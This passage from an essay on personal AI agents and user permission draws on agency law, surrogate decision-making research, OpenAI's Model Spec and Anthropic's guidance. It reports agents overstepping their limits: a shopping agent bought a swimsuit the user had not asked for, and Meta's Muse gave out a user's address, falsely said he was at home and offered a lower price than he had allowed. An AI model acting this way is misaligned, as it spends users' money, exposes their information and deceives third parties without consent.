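The swimsuit purchase clearly fails the test, because "Show me some alternatives" doesn't imply "buy one", and a reasonable assistant who had asked for approval would have waited for it. The keyboard is less clear. Telling a buyer where to collect an item is arguably part of selling it, and a human helper with full access to Robb's account might have thought so too. Pretending that Robb was at home is much harder to defend. So is Muse's apparent suggestion to a buyer of another item that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged was an error.

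Section 2.02 doesn't bind Muse, because the *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. It is still a useful standard for designing an AI agent. Users should also be aware that a deal may hold even when the agent exceeded its instructions, because the law protects outsiders who reasonably relied on what the principal led them to believe.

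### Relatives who decide for patients

When a patient is too ill to decide about treatment, doctors in many places ask a relative to act as a surrogate and choose what the patient would have chosen. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' choices, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and the surrogates tried to predict their answers.

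Surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed those wishes with them beforehand. These surrogates were mostly husbands, wives and children, who had decades of evidence and every reason to care about the answer. An agent with a few months of receipts should probably be modest about its guesses on anything that serious, though minor preferences, such as for an aisle seat, may be easier to guess.

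Better prediction might be possible. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical "patient preference predictor", which would estimate what a patient wants from surveys of similar people. But even if it were right 95% of the time, doctors would still ask a patient who was awake and able to answer. Relatives get to decide mainly because the patient can't, rather than because they guess accurately.

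Unlike an unconscious patient, a personal agent's user can nearly always answer, though not always right away. The closest parallel is a user who is asleep at two in the morning when their flight is cancelled and only one seat is left on the next. Acting on a guess may then be the agent's best option, particularly if the user has already said it may rebook in an emergency.

### What OpenAI tells its models

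In September 2025, OpenAI added rules for agents to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an agent should work like a consultant under a scope of work, with the client's explicit or implicit agreement on permitted actions, subgoals and costs.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks the model to respond to an unclear request with an answer that works under several readings or with a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions "as appropriate". The model should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person wants, and not bother them with trivial questions. If it is acting in the world and the user's goals are unclear, it should minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. These instructions are close to the decision theory in the earlier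 sections.

OpenAI's rules on autonomy are stricter. Before a long task, the model and the user need to agree on what the model may do, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a business trip to London booked through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the model lists its plan: non-stop flights (which it says it is assuming), three nights near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish. In the same message, it asks for corrections and permission to proceed. Afterwards, the model can weigh whether to ask about a detail or fill it in itself, but it needs permission to go outside the agreed scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest.

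A separate rule for side effects is that the model should prefer steps it can reverse itself and avoid lasting surprises. If a user asks it to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails, it should show the user the list before unsubscribing and offer to archive the emails instead of deleting them.

OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't address. The revised Spec also distinguishes prediction from permission more or less explicitly. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, the model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it can't treat its forecast of what they will eventually decide as a decision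 they have already made.

Some of the new examples show how OpenAI wants this to work:

- A model comparing job offers may use priorities that the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes.
- A model with permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 must still stop if the bank details change, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*.
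- A model told to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.
- A user who once asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse, and now wants a chocolate cake, gets one question and then the cake. Cupcakes for their child's class need no question.

The strongest counterexample to the idea that a good guess is enough is a takeaway order. The user asks for chicken pad thai from any nearby restaurant for under $20, and an old order confirmation in their email mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether to add a note about the allergy. Ordering without the note is wrong, but so is adding it without asking, because the user never told the model about the allergy and hasn't agreed to tell this restaurant. In his post, thezvi accepts the general point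 but finds the example odd, since pad thai normally comes with peanuts. Many people would probably also rather not be asked, because almost everyone with a severe allergy wants the kitchen to know and disclosing it does little harm. The question is easier to defend as a way to check that the allergy information is still correct and that pad thai is a sensible order.

In 2025, OpenAI's rule on side effects was a root-level rule, which users can't override. It is now a user-level default, which users can explicitly waive. This may make little difference, because users could already authorise side effects by agreeing to a scope, but it leaves the choice to the user, which fits the argument for permission. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

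### What Anthropic tells Claude

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, much of which Askell and Carlsmith wrote, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking and then doing other work in the meantime, or making choices that are easy to see and reverse. Pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action.

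That last point implies that pausing has a downside, which makes the approach closer to weighing benefits against harms than OpenAI's agreed scopes are. In practice, the two approaches should often lead to the same decision. They would differ when an agent is confident and the action is useful and harmless, but the user hasn't authorised it.

### What the products need approval for

Companies can't rely on a model's judgement alone, so they also build approval steps into the product, like the Custom Rules for dots and Muse's checks before purchases and emails. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* explains that, by default, its coding agent can read the files in its directory without approval but has to ask before it changes anything. Users can grant lasting permission for routine tasks. The same document gives the example of an agent that notices a company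 is paying for too many software subscriptions. The company would probably want a person to approve before the agent cancelled any.

The swimsuit and keyboard cases suggest two ways of drawing these lines badly. Instinct's rule, as Benning describes it, depended on the method of payment, but she cared about any purchase, whether by card or store credit. A rule about effects ("ask before anything of the user's is spent") would have covered store credit, loyalty points and gift cards without anyone having to anticipate each one.

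Robb's permission was attached to an account, so one "always allow" apparently covered reading messages, haggling, accepting an offer and giving out an address, although he would have answered differently about each. Separate permissions would have meant more choices, but he could have made them when he connected the account instead of at the front door.

A company could also add a checker like the one built by She and colleagues, which separately checks whether the request supports the agent's choice of tool, the details it fills in, and its reading of the instruction. On a set of safety tests, it misjudged 2.1% of the runs that had gone wrong, compared with 44.3% for a language model that simply gave its opinion. This checker should catch the bikini purchase, because a request for alternatives doesn't support buying anything. It might well miss the address, which came from Robb's own profile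 and was exactly what the buyer needed, even though tracing information to the user doesn't show that the user agreed to share it.

Limits set outside the agent are another safeguard. In October, Apple announced new controls on what agents can access on a Mac, including mail, messages and browsing history. A columnist had reported that Muse watched his notifications without his permission, but Meta says users have to turn that feature on. If the operating system enforces a permission, it matters less whether the agent has understood it.

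### Getting agreement without stopping to ask

An agent often has options besides asking first or going ahead. It can do the work and leave the commitment to the user, or get permission in advance for a whole class of actions. These arrangements differ mainly in what happens if the user says nothing.

| | If the user doesn't respond | The swimsuit | The keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Nothing happens | A filled basket, not paid for | A reply to the buyer, not sent |
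| Hold | The hold runs out | The item set aside, if the shop allows it | The keyboard reserved until the evening |
| Limit set in advance | The agent acts within it | A spending cap that includes store credit | A minimum price, and no address until Robb confirms |
| Notice with time to undo | The action stands | Works if the shop accepts cancellations | Works for an offer, not for the address |

Drafts are the safest of these, and they suit messages particularly well because reading a message takes less effort than writing one. But they still need the user's attention, and if Robb takes six hours to press "send", the buyer may buy another keyboard.

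Holds give the user more time to decide, but they also burden other people. A restaurant that keeps a table for an agent's undecided user may turn other guests away, so an agent that holds five tables to keep its user's options open affects people who never agreed to it.

A user can give real permission once, by setting a limit in advance, but the limit has to cover more than the amount of each purchase. With a cap of 50 euros per purchase, an agent that buys something every day can spend 1,500 euros in a month, so the total needs a cap as well. OpenAI's invoice example adds a condition about the bank account, since a changed account is a common sign of fraud. Spending limits also don't restrict what an agent may reveal, so the user has to state who may learn what and when, such as "give buyers the address after I've accepted their offer".

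Notifying the user and allowing time to undo the action demands the least of them, but it treats silence as consent. That is reasonable if the user has agreed to the arrangement, reads the notice in time and can restore things to how they were. Benning got an email confirming the order, but she couldn't cancel it. In the European Union she could usually have returned the bikini within 14 days, but that right doesn't cover flights or concert tickets. For the keyboard, the agent could have waited an hour before accepting an offer so that Robb could object. An hour's notice after sending the address would have been useless, because the buyer would still have known the address after the message was deleted.
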